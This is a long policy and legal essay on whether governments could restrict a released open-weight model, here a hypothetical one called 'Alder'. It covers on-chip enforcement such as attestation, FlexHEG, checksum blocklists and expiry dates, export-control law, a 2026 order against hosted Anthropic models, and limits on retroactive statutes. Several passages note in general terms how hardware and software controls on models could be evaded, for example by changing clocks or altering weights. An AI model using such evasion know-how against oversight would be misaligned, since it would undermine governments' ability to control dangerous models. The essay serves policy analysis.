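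An expiry date is harder to enforce than a key. Weights are only numbers, so the program that runs them has to check the date. That program could be set to stop working after June 1, but users could switch to another program or change the computer's clock. A reliable expiry date needs hardware that keeps its own time and controls access to the key. Gomes describes a research system called Keyfort that offers secure timekeeping and prevents users from returning it to an earlier state. Its reported tests of moving protected programs between machines involved at most 16 kilobytes of stored data, whereas a large model takes up many gigabytes.

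Gomes would put expiry dates on chips instead of models. A chip would check its operating licence without an internet connection, then slow down or stop if nobody had renewed the licence. This could enforce a general rule about the use of chips, but an expired licence would affect everything running on the chip, not just Alder.

None of these changes to the model can control a version that is already public. Filtering has to happen before training, and tamper resistance and locks have to be in the files before anyone downloads them. Alder's developer could publish a safer version in June, but people who have the January files could keep using them. Controls on chips are the one possible exception, because a government might be able to change what chips will run even after a model is released.

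### Chips that refuse to run listed models

A chip that enforces rules needs a way to show what it is doing, and *attestation* is one such method. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that keeps out other software on the machine. FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, is a 2025 proposal to put AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules on their use. The rules could be updated, so in June officials could in theory add Alder to a list of banned models.

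Enforcing rules through chips would require hardware that mostly does not exist yet. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), proposals for on-chip enforcement are still largely policy ideas, not designs engineers could build. Trusted execution environments do exist, but most run on general-purpose processors. Gomes cites tests in which graphics chips ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as those processors on average. Engineers might add some FlexHEG features to existing chips, but the full system would need new ones, and the old chips would keep working for years.

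The chip would also have to recognize Alder. One Substack writer, andrekramermsc, suggests that advanced chips compute a checksum of a model's weights before running it. To prevent secret AI development, the chips would run only openly published weights, including Alder's. A government could use the same check to block listed models, but any altered copy would have a different checksum and would still run.

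A list of approved models would close that gap, because the chip would reject any model not on the list. But it would also reject a hospital's own fine-tuned model until someone approved it. So many derivatives appear every day that the approving body would need either a huge staff or a very quick check, and a quick check might miss a disguised copy of Alder.

The chip could instead check for weights similar to Alder's. Gomes lists model fingerprinting, which is meant to identify a model from its characteristic features, as a defence against unauthorized copying. For a blocklist, the fingerprint would have to survive compression, retraining and merging. Officials would also have to decide how similar a model must be to Alder before the chip blocks it. Requiring a close match would let altered copies through, but accepting a looser one would block lawful models that share some of Alder's weights.

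Even a perfect blocklist would need to be on most of the chips that people could use. Gomes argues that rules for new chips would be enough to start with, because the share of uncontrolled computing power would fall over time. He compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. The comparison works less well for a banned model, because each car that stops using leaded petrol reduces pollution a little, while someone who wants to misuse Alder needs only one suitable machine without the controls. Like other controls on computing, a blocklist would be more effective against very large models than against small ones.

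### Hardware rules as an alternative to limits on access

Gomes nevertheless thinks it is better to regulate hardware than the distribution of weights. He argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will turn to unofficial copies or foreign providers that are harder to monitor. Poorer countries would lose the most from such restrictions. He cites research that found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI needs. Open models let people elsewhere adapt a system that someone else has paid to train, and they can often do this on ordinary servers.

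Gomes's evidence that restrictions push users elsewhere is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither example shows what happens when a government restricts an open-weight model. The smuggling case also suggests that people will evade controls on hardware, which is a problem for his own proposal. He accepts that limits on access can reduce some risks, especially from extremely capable models.

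The rules he proposes would do little to stop Alder. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body. The most capable models could run only on registered machines, to prevent unauthorized copying. The records and reports would not stop Alder from running. The registration rule could stop it on controlled chips, but only if Alder were capable enough to be covered and the chips could recognize it. That rule is also hard to reconcile with open release.

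Gomes cites a warning from the researcher Jai Vipra that governments could use such chips to monitor and shut down any computing they disliked, including normal business activity. FlexHEG's designers hope to protect privacy by having chips report only a conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below a legal limit. Gomes acknowledges that researchers are still working out how to do this at scale.

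A remote off-switch could also deter people from buying the chips, even in allied countries, according to Lennart Heim, another researcher Gomes cites. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, much as some nuclear weapons need authorization from more than one person. He also wants public oversight, tamper-evident records and rules that expire unless renewed.

These protections would make the system harder to abuse, but also less useful for enforcing a national-security order. If other governments had to agree, the United States could not block Alder on its own in June. If the United States could act alone, foreign buyers would have good reason to choose other chips.

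## The export-control exclusion for published software

No technical design can restore control over the January copies, so a government that wants to restrict Alder in June has to use the law. BIS can impose an export licence requirement with a single letter, as it did to Anthropic. But section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published software and technology from the regulations, and by June Alder has been public for almost five months.

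### What counts as published

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published, and so is not subject to the EAR, once it is "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This protects a file better than not needing a licence, because BIS can start requiring a licence for an item that is subject to the EAR, either by letter or by adding it to the control list. BIS would have to change the definition of "published" before it could reach a published file.

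The exclusion covers only unclassified technology and software, so posting a classified military model online would not free it from control. A commercial model like Alder is unclassified. BIS has described AI models as software programs and listed their weights as technology, and the exclusion covers both.

The section gives five examples of making something public, and the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. Four are libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy, and public distribution in any form, including on a website open to everyone. An ordinary Hugging Face page fits the website example. The fifth is material submitted to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends it to become public once accepted. A university laboratory might therefore be able to send unreleased weights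 to a foreign co-author without a licence. But this fifth example lists datasets and algorithms, not weights, so the laboratory would have to argue that weights are "some other representation of knowledge".

The exclusion depends on whether software is public, not on how dangerous it is. A harmless translation model and a model that could help someone make a pathogen are both outside the EAR once they are public. The EAR still controls some published encryption software and published files that machines can use to make firearms, but neither exception covers model weights.

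Two main reasons support excluding published material from export controls. Harvard Law Review links the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The other reason is practical, since a licence requirement achieves little if buyers abroad can download the same file for free.

The text has no rule on whether publication can be undone. Suppose Alder's developer deletes its page in May, before BIS acts. The definition covers software that "has been made available", which suggests that one past publication is enough. If Alder has an open licence and mirrors still offer it, the question hardly matters, because the model is still publicly available. A model that was public for an afternoon and never reposted would be a harder case.

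### Open licences, use limits and leaks

It is close to settled that weights under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT count as published. These licences carry small conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice, but if such conditions counted as restrictions on dissemination, hardly any open-source software would qualify. BIS has also applied the definition to weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, referred to models that had been "published" under section 734.7 and described not requiring export licences for open weights as the agency's general practice.

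It is less certain that weights count as published when the licence limits their use. A ban on military use, like the one in Meta's licence, restricts what people do with the model, whereas section 734.7 concerns restrictions on passing it on. If the licence lets anyone give the file to anyone else, the natural reading is that the weights are published. The argument is weaker if recipients may share the file only with people who accept the same terms, and weaker still if the licence excludes certain countries or companies. Section 734.7 does not specify how restrictive a licence can be before the weights no longer count as published.

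Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Diffusion Rule, describes the exempt models more loosely, as those with "widely available model weights". A model could be widely available without being published in the legal sense. Meta's first LLaMA release, which went only to approved researchers, probably did not meet the legal definition. A download page open to anyone who clicks "accept" is closer to the example of a subscription open to all.

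The least settled question is whether leaked weights, such as LLaMA's, count as published. Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make the software available. On one reading, a public torrent is enough, because anyone can get the file and a licence requirement would no longer keep it from foreign buyers. On the other, the developer's restrictions still apply in law even if thousands of people ignore them, so the weights are not available "without restrictions".

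The second reading seems to fit the words better, and it avoids letting any thief end an export control. The Diffusion Rule gives it a little support. BIS listed "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among the people who could use a closed model, so it evidently did not think theft alone made a model public. However, a thief who keeps the files is different from one who posts them for everyone. The rule's security guidelines for data centres also did not apply to "intentional publication" of weights, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text. BIS may have chosen the word "intentional" to exclude leaks, but it applied only to those guidelines.

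Whether a leak counts as publication would matter most to American hosts. If it does, a host can let anyone in the world download the files without a licence from BIS, although the developer may still have a copyright claim. If it does not, and the weights are on the control list, every foreign download could be an unlicensed export.

### How the Diffusion Rule treated weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave companies until May 15 to comply. Its entry for model weights, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The count included later fine-tuning but not data collection. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

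Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally refuse one if the end user was based outside the United States and 18 listed allied countries and territories. The agency explained that weights are easy to copy, and that after even one diversion "it would be difficult to prevent further dissemination across the world".

A note to the entry excluded published weights, which section 734.7 already put outside the EAR. It also excluded derivatives of published models, including unpublished ones, if the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a second figure, whichever was higher. Without this exclusion, the entry could have covered a hospital that fine-tuned a very large open model on patient records and kept the result private, because the new weights would be unpublished and their total training could exceed 10²⁶ operations.

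That second figure, called *N* here, was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The 25% limit was the higher of the two limits when *N* exceeded 8 × 10²⁵. If *N* was 4 × 10²⁶, for example, the hospital could add up to 10²⁶ operations of its own.

*N* also determined which closed models BIS controlled, because another note excluded any model trained with fewer than *N* operations. A closed model was therefore covered only if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and at least *N*.

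| Operations needed to match the best open model (*N*) | Operations used to train the closed model (*C*) | Did 4E091 cover the closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | No; *C* is below 10²⁶ |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No; *C* is below *N* |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The second and third rows have the same closed model, which drops out of the controls once someone has published a stronger one. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free. The definition of "published" does not depend on nationality, so a release by a Chinese company could have ended the controls on an American company's closed model.

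*N* would have been hard to calculate because it was the computing needed to reach a level of ability, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks, and not the computing the open model's developer had used. A company with better training methods can reach the same level with fewer operations, and BIS said that closed developers had such methods. In BIS's summary, the notes included no rule about whose methods to assume. Companies could classify their own models, ask BIS to do it, or rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

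BIS presented the exclusion of open weights as a choice it might revisit. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It decided that "for now" the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks, citing small research groups and companies that build translation tools. Gomes rightly objects that the exclusion left most open-source development outside the controls, but the controls were meant for models that only a few companies had. BIS also believed that licensing would do little about models already available from foreign sources.

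On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the rule from the regulations 18 months later, effective November 19, and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it.

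In the meantime, the rule was no longer in effect but remained formally in place, though some accounts described it as already gone. The rescission also removed the clearest official statement that section 734.7 applies to weights. That section's general definition of "published" remains, and its wording covers an openly licensed model even without 4E091.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

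The Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access, so foreign customers could keep using even the most advanced American models over the internet. BIS counted this as one of the rule's advantages. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off that kind of access.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026. It applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies from its deemed-export requirement. That evening, a programmer, Simon Willison, ran a script that sent Fable a short message every minute. The model last responded just before 9:58 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and was unavailable a minute later.

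Bloomberg published the "is informed" letter on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited two authorities. The first was section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This provision seems to fit a new AI model better, but it leaves open whether using the model over the internet is an export.

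The letter relied on both meanings of *export*: sending the model abroad and releasing it to foreigners inside the United States. But the weights never leave the provider's servers, and according to the essay in Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The essay also compares hosted models with compiled software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Distillation is similar, because a rival uses a model's answers to build an imitation. If the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a release of the source, the chance of distillation should not make an answer a release of the model.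 This argument is strong for users inside the United States but matters less for users abroad, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports.

Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. A detailed answer about designing a restricted weapon part might qualify. Just Security similarly distinguishes controls on a model's outputs from controls on its weights, since a foreign adversary can benefit from the answers without having the model. But the June letter named the two models and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer. This theory would also be a poor basis for blocking people who use the model for unrelated tasks, such as writing emails.

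The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since giving them a copy probably is a release of technology. An order limited to those employees would have been much easier to defend, and customers would hardly have noticed it.

Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7 might have given Anthropic a defence. This seems doubtful for the models themselves. Anyone could subscribe to Fable, but subscribers received answers and never the weights, so Anthropic had not made the model file available to the public. The defence would be more plausible if the government argued that the answers were the controlled technology, because section 734.7's definition of "published" includes subscriptions open to anyone. Even then, an answer written for one customer is not obviously published.

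The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. It argued that neither the statute nor the EAR's definition of an export supports treating access to a hosted model as a release. It also argued that the models are protected as informational materials, a claim that belongs to the law on speech and sanctions. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day, in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, that both models were expected to return.

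Critics of the order have argued that it failed because users had alternatives. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is difficult to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. Anthropic had said of the flaw that prompted the order that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

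These releases show that foreign customers had alternatives, but Z.ai cannot have built its model in response to the order, because one day is too short to develop one. Anthropic also agreed to additional safeguards in return for Commerce lifting the controls, and the government may have ended the order because it had secured those safeguards.

Whatever its legal merits, the order stopped two released products worldwide for 18 days. It worked because Anthropic controlled every copy that customers used and chose to comply at once. If Commerce had sent the same letter to Alder's developer, the developer could have replied that Alder is published and therefore not subject to the EAR. Even if the developer had obeyed, the copies already in circulation would have kept running.

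### What removing the exclusion would change

BIS could try to avoid the first of these problems by amending the definition. Suppose that on June 1 it adds a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps the weights of large AI models subject to the EAR after publication, much as it already does for some encryption software. That paragraph alone would not require anyone to get a licence. BIS would also need a new entry on the control list, since it has rescinded 4E091. Assume that the new entry covers Alder, treats weights as technology and requires a licence for every foreign destination.

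The drafters could not copy the old notes, which used the best published model to determine which closed models were exempt. Under that rule, the release of Alder would exempt every weaker closed model while Alder itself stayed controlled. The new entry would therefore need a threshold that did not depend on open models.

From June 1, each download of Alder from a repository in the United States to another country would be an export that needs a licence. The host could block foreign internet addresses, but some users would hide their location. Because the entry treats weights as technology, a download by a foreign student in Boston could also be a deemed export. The host would then face the same problem as Anthropic, sorting users by nationality, and would probably choose the same solution, removing the model for everyone. That would take Alder off American sites, even though the rule doesn't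 mention withdrawal.

The amendment would not settle what happens when an American cloud company runs Alder for a customer in France. The weights stay in the United States, so the dispute over Fable would recur with Alder.

If an American programmer in Ohio reposts Alder on a server in Germany, the upload needs a licence. Joining a public torrent would be just as risky, because the software may send pieces of the file to people in other countries. Handing a hard drive to another American in the United States would not be an export. A law-abiding programmer would probably stop sharing the file online, but an anonymous one might not. Prosecutors would have to identify the uploader and, in a criminal case, would usually have to prove that the uploader knew about the restriction.

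American export law can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The Diffusion Rule required licences for *re-exports*, from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. A similar entry, by its terms, would cover a German mirror that sends Alder to a user in Indonesia or Germany, and would reach almost every copy in circulation. BIS could put pressure on an operator that has American customers, suppliers or bank accounts, but it would have little power over a volunteer with a server in a country that does not cooperate. That volunteer's mirror alone could supply everyone the American hosts had turned away.

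The student in Jakarta could keep using Alder, but posting a derivative might require a licence if the new entry covered altered versions, as the Diffusion Rule's provision on foreign-made weights did. BIS would have to find the derivatives to enforce that requirement.

A model that a Chinese or French company trains abroad is not American, so BIS would need another basis for control. According to AGORA, the Diffusion Rule's provision on foreign-made weights applied to a model trained in a foreign facility if the facility or a major component, such as its advanced chips, was itself subject to the EAR. Without the exclusion for published weights, a Chinese company that trained a large model on such chips would need an American licence to publish it, and would be unlikely to apply for one. BIS would also have to prove which chips the company had used, and the rule would not cover a model trained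 entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction.

The amendment also would not keep foreign models out of the United States. An American company that downloads a Chinese model is importing it, and export law does not prohibit that. But once an American host had the model, sending it abroad would be an export. The host might need a licence to send the model back to China, even though anyone there could already download it from a local site.

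The amendment would therefore mostly affect American hosts and people who intend to obey the law, and would have the least effect on foreign mirrors. An article in Just Security takes a similar view of export controls on open models generally, predicting that they would be "porous and ineffective" while disrupting innovation and reducing American influence. The article favors having officials assess each model's risks and decide how its developer may release it. That could prevent a dangerous release, but it would not help with Alder, which has already been released.

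The prediction is probably right about determined users but less convincing about very large models, which depend more on commercial data centres. Even so, the amendment would have to survive a constitutional challenge before it could delay anyone.

### Khawam's chokepoints

If Khawam is right that export controls can still work at chokepoints, officials have to find places that a product or its makers cannot easily avoid.

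The June order and the hypothetical amendment help show where those places might be. Before release, the developer's servers are a chokepoint, because the weights must leave them to reach anyone else. For a hosted model, they remain one as long as the company keeps the weights secure. After an open release, a large American host is at best a partial chokepoint, since users can go to another site, and a public torrent is not one at all.

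Chips are different because publishing a model does not create more of them. Someone can copy Alder in minutes, but running a very large model for many users, or training its successor, still takes a lot of hardware. Khawam's position is therefore compatible with pessimism about controls on published weights. Export law might limit what people can do with a model at scale, or what a foreign developer can build next, without recovering any published copies.

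BIS's recent choices are consistent with this. The November rule that formally ended the controls on closed weights also tightened the controls on chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries of concern. The rule's list of main changes does not include section 734.7's treatment of published weights.

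## When a new law may reach releases already made

Suppose BIS removes the exclusion for published weights on June 1. Between January and May, people around the world downloaded Alder without a licence, and the developer broke no law by letting them. BIS could not easily punish the developer for those downloads, because American law limits rules that change the legal consequences of past acts. Those limits give much less protection to people who continue to share, host or keep the file after June 1.

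The limits on a retroactive rule depend on who makes it and whether it punishes anyone. The Constitution bars Congress from punishing an act that was lawful when someone did it. For civil statutes, courts assume that Congress meant to cover only later events unless it clearly said otherwise. An agency such as BIS can make a retroactive rule only if Congress has expressly authorized it to.

### Punishment for a lawful act

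Article I of the Constitution provides that no "ex post facto Law shall be passed". In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court listed four kinds of law that violate this clause. ATF, the federal firearms agency, quotes the list in *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018), a rule on rifle attachments. Congress may not punish someone for an act that became a crime only after they did it. It also may not treat a past crime as a more serious one, increase the punishment for it, or relax the evidence needed to convict the offender.

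If publishing Alder in January was legal at the time, a later law that imposed a prison sentence for it would violate the Constitution's Ex Post Facto Clause. Congress could not avoid this by stating clearly that the law applies to past releases, because the clause limits what Congress can enact, not just how courts interpret statutes.

Congress could call the penalty a civil fine instead, but that label wouldn't be decisive. Courts have considered whether a civil penalty is so punitive in practice that it amounts to punishment. They might treat a large fine meant to make an example of Alder's developer as punishment, but a modest charge to cover the cost of responding to Alder would be easier to defend.

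The Ex Post Facto Clause does not protect someone who continues doing something after it becomes illegal. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). Sig Samuels kept whisky, wine and beer at his home in Georgia, all of it bought lawfully before 1915. In 1917, Georgia banned possession of liquor even for home use, and a deputy sheriff later seized it all. The Court held that the law was not ex post facto because it penalized Samuels for still having the liquor after the ban, not for having bought it.

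Justice Butler dissented because he considered it "oppressive and arbitrary" to destroy a private supply that had nothing to do with the liquor trade. But he relied on the guarantee of due process, not on the Ex Post Facto Clause. In gun cases, later courts have followed the majority's reasoning. ATF cites the case of a man named Mitchell, who had been convicted of domestic violence and had bought his gun, both before Congress banned people with such convictions from having guns. An appeals court held that neither date mattered, because the crime was having the gun after the ban.

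The hospital that downloaded Alder in February is in much the same position as Samuels. If Congress bans possession from July 1, the hospital cannot defend itself by saying the download was lawful, because the offence would be keeping the file in July.

The same sentence of the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that declare particular people guilty and punish them without a trial. A statute that named Alder's developer and fined it would probably violate this ban as well. A statute covering every model above some level of capability would be less likely to violate it, even if Alder were the only such model at the time.

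### Civil statutes and the Landgraf test

Most rules for AI models would be civil, and the main case on whether a new civil law applies to earlier conduct is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A colleague sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf at work in the mid-1980s, when the law gave her no right to damages. Congress created that right in November 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Court held that she could not use it.

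Under the test in *Landgraf*, a court first checks whether Congress expressly stated which events the statute covers. If so, the court applies the statute as written, unless the Constitution forbids it. If not, the court decides whether the statute would have a retroactive effect, which means taking away rights that someone had when they acted, increasing their liability for past conduct, or imposing new duties on transactions already completed. A statute with such an effect does not apply to earlier events without clear evidence that Congress wanted it to.

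Saying that a law takes effect immediately is not clear enough to make it cover earlier conduct. The 1991 statute said this, and the Court held that the language did not "even arguably" suggest such coverage. A 1990 version had expressly applied many of its provisions to older cases, and the president vetoed it partly for that reason. If Congress passed a civil charge on releases of powerful open models and wrote only that it took effect on June 1, Alder's developer would owe nothing for the January release.

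If Congress did expressly make the statute reach back to January, the developer would have weaker grounds to challenge it. The Court described the constitutional barriers to retroactive civil laws as "now modest". Due process still requires a justification for applying a law retroactively, and a reason that justifies a future rule may not justify a retroactive one. But the Court accepted that retroactive laws can have legitimate purposes, such as responding to an emergency or stopping people from evading a new law just before it passes.

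Evasion is a realistic concern with open weights, because a developer could publish them before a bill to restrict releases becomes law. If such a bill were introduced in March and a developer rushed to publish in May, Congress could apply the civil parts of the law from the day the bill was introduced. That would be easier to justify than applying them from January, when Alder's developer had no warning.

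A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets the expectations of people who relied on the old one. Applying a new law to a court order about future behaviour is not retroactive either, even if the lawsuit began before the law was passed. The Court gave the example of a 1921 decision that reviewed an injunction against picketing under a statute passed during the appeal. In the same way, a judge in a case filed in April could apply a June statute and order a repository to stop offering Alder.

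Liability for later harm is harder to classify. Suppose the June statute makes developers pay for damage done with their open models, and in August a criminal uses a copy of Alder downloaded in February to break into a company's network. The government could point out that the damage happened after the statute passed. The developer could reply that its only relevant act was the January release, just as the damages in *Landgraf* related to the earlier harassment. The developer seems to have the better argument, because nothing it could have done after June would have prevented the break-in. Its argument would be much weaker if it had left its download page up and the criminal had downloaded the file there in July.

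### What an agency can do about the past

The limits are stricter for agencies. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a general power to make rules does not include the power to make retroactive ones "unless that power is conveyed by Congress in express terms". The case arose from a 1981 rule that changed how Medicare, the public health insurance programme, calculated payments to hospitals. A court struck the rule down because the government had adopted it without public notice and comment. In 1984 the government reissued it, backdated it to July 1981, and made seven hospitals return more than $2 million. The Supreme Court unanimously held the backdated rule invalid.

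BIS could therefore amend section 734.7 in June to require licences for downloads from then on, but it could not backdate the change to January and penalize the developer for five months of unlicensed exports unless a statute expressly allowed it to.

Justice Scalia, in a separate opinion in *Bowen*, called this kind of effect "secondary" retroactivity. His example was a tax on the future income of trusts that people had set up when such income was tax-free. The tax makes the decision to set up a trust less attractive in hindsight, but it does not change what the law was when people made that decision. Scalia added that a rule might still be unlawful if it unreasonably destroyed the value of large investments made in reliance on the old one. A company that had built its main product on Alder could make this argument against many agencies. The argument would be harder to make against BIS,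 because Scalia relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted BIS's export-control work from most of that Act. The main holding in *Bowen* does not depend on the Act.

BIS might also try to avoid the problem by saying that it had not changed the rule. An agency that interprets an existing rule is, in theory, explaining what the law already was. According to Scalia, an agency can also apply an interpretation to past conduct when it decides an individual case, provided that no earlier interpretation was in effect. BIS would struggle to do this with a model under Apache 2.0, because it has already referred to open weights as published. But it has never settled whether a licence that limits who may receive the file makes a model unpublished. A developer that used such a licence in January faces a bigger risk from the vagueness of section 734.7 than from a backdated amendment,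 because BIS could argue in June that the model had been subject to the EAR all along.

### The order to destroy bump stocks

The federal government recently tried to make people destroy bump stocks they had bought lawfully. These attachments use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Between 2008 and 2017, ATF decided several times that particular bump stocks were not machine guns, so anyone could buy them without a background check. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people at a concert.

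In December 2018, ATF reversed its position and classified the devices as machine guns, which federal law bans. Owners had until March 26, 2019 to destroy them or leave them at an ATF office. Objectors argued that the rule was ex post facto and violated *Bowen*. ATF replied that it would punish only possession after the deadline, and cited the decision against Samuels. The 90 days' notice supported this answer because it gave every owner time to comply.

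The bump-stock rule failed for a different reason. In *Garland v. Cargill*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court held that ATF had exceeded its authority because a rifle with a non-mechanical bump stock does not meet Congress's definition of a machine gun. ATF deleted the bump-stock language from its regulations in May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

An order against Alder could fail in the same way even if it were perfectly timed. BIS would need a statute that covers holding or hosting a file, but its main powers concern exports. A ban passed by Congress would avoid this problem but would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

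The bump-stock rule also gives some idea of how many people would obey such a law. One commenter on the draft rule put the number of devices at 519,927. According to the Federal Register, owners handed in about 965, or roughly one in 540. Owners could also destroy the devices at home, and some certainly did, so this ratio is not the compliance rate. Nobody can say how many devices remained. ATF noted that they had no serial numbers, so the government had no list of owners to check, and copies of Alder are even harder to count.

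### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Two businesses, The Modern Sportsman and RW Arms, destroyed their bump stocks and sued for compensation. Their case has lasted more than seven years.

The Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, dismissed the case in 2019. It reasoned that banning dangerous goods is an exercise of the police power, the general power to protect public health and safety, and not a taking. The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that the owners had no property right to be free from a valid interpretation of the law on machine guns (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2026). In a related case, it treated this limit as part of the owners' title to the devices (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021). One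 judge, Evan Wallach, would have relied on the police power instead.

After *Cargill*, the interpretation was no longer valid, and the owners revived their claim. The government argued that it had taken nothing because it had only told owners to destroy their own property. The court rejected that argument in May 2025, according to Inverse Condemnation (2025), a blog on property law. The court held that a formal demand backed by criminal penalties is enough for a taking, as in a 2015 Supreme Court case about farmers who had to give the government part of their raisin crop. Inverse Condemnation (2026) reports that the court again treated the order as a possible physical taking in June 2026.

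These rulings don't settle how courts would treat AI models. The government could not easily use the appeals court's reasoning against the hospital, because no law comparable to the machine-gun law limited the hospital's rights when it downloaded Alder. The government would have to rely on the police power instead. *Samuels* supports that argument, since the Supreme Court let Georgia destroy the liquor without paying for it. But *Samuels* involved state law, and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, points out that every Supreme Court case ATF cited on this question did too. Lower courts, however, have applied the same idea to federal bans.

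Even a successful takings claim might bring the hospital very little money, because a free download has no obvious market price. A version the hospital had paid to fine-tune could be valuable. But compensation would not give the hospital a right to keep the file, so takings law affects how much a possession ban would cost the government more than whether the government can impose one.

The government would probably not owe compensation for a ban on distribution. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling eagle parts was not a taking, even for parts collected before the ban, because owners could keep them. A host that had to stop offering Alder could likewise keep its servers and, unless another rule forbade it, its own copy of the model.

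### Four rules for one released model

The results of these tests differ from rule to rule, even when the rules concern the same model and take effect on the same day. The table shows the results if Congress passes each rule on June 1, leaving aside free-speech objections.

| Rule | Main legal obstacle | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must pay a fine for releasing Alder in January | Ex Post Facto Clause if the fine is a punishment; otherwise, the need for clear words and a good reason for looking back | No copy disappears |
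| The developer must delete its download page by June 8 | Few timing problems if the duty concerns only a page it still controls | Downloads from that page stop; mirrors continue |
| No one may host Alder from June 15 | No retroactivity in the legal sense; possible disputes over existing contracts | Large American hosts drop it; foreign hosts and torrents remain |
| No one may possess Alder from July 1 | No ex post facto problem after fair notice; possible claims for compensation | Careful organizations delete it; others may not |

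The retroactive fine is the hardest to defend and achieves the least. It might discourage other developers, but a fine that applied only to future releases would discourage them just as well without the constitutional risk. The main reason to make the fine retroactive would be to punish this developer, and courts distrust that motive most.

Whether a duty to delete the page applies to the original release depends on how the law is worded. If a developer published a model in January and its page still provides copies in June, a law requiring the developer to stop providing them would govern present conduct. A law making it responsible for removing every copy descended from its upload would impose a new duty because of a completed release, and would need clear language under *Landgraf*. The developer also could not comply with it. Deleting the page is easy but may affect only a small part of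 the supply.

A hosting ban reaches more copies because it also covers mirrors and renamed versions, if hosts can identify them. A cloud company might object that it had already sold a year's access to Alder in March. Contracts are among the areas where the Supreme Court has most often applied the presumption against retroactivity, so Congress would be wise to mention existing contracts in the law. But a customer can hardly expect a contract to exempt a service from all later laws. In *Bowen*, Scalia thought it beyond question that the government could apply its new payment formula to future costs, even if hospitals had signed long-term contracts under the old one.

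The possession ban has the widest reach in theory. It covers the hospital, the student in Jakarta if the law applies abroad, and anyone with an old backup. Prosecutors would have to find the copy, and they would probably have to prove that the person knew about it. Knowledge would be difficult to prove if the model were inside a commercial product. A shorter deadline would leave less time for people to pass the model on, but it would make the ban look less fair. A 90-day deadline like ATF's would give Alder's holders until the end of August.

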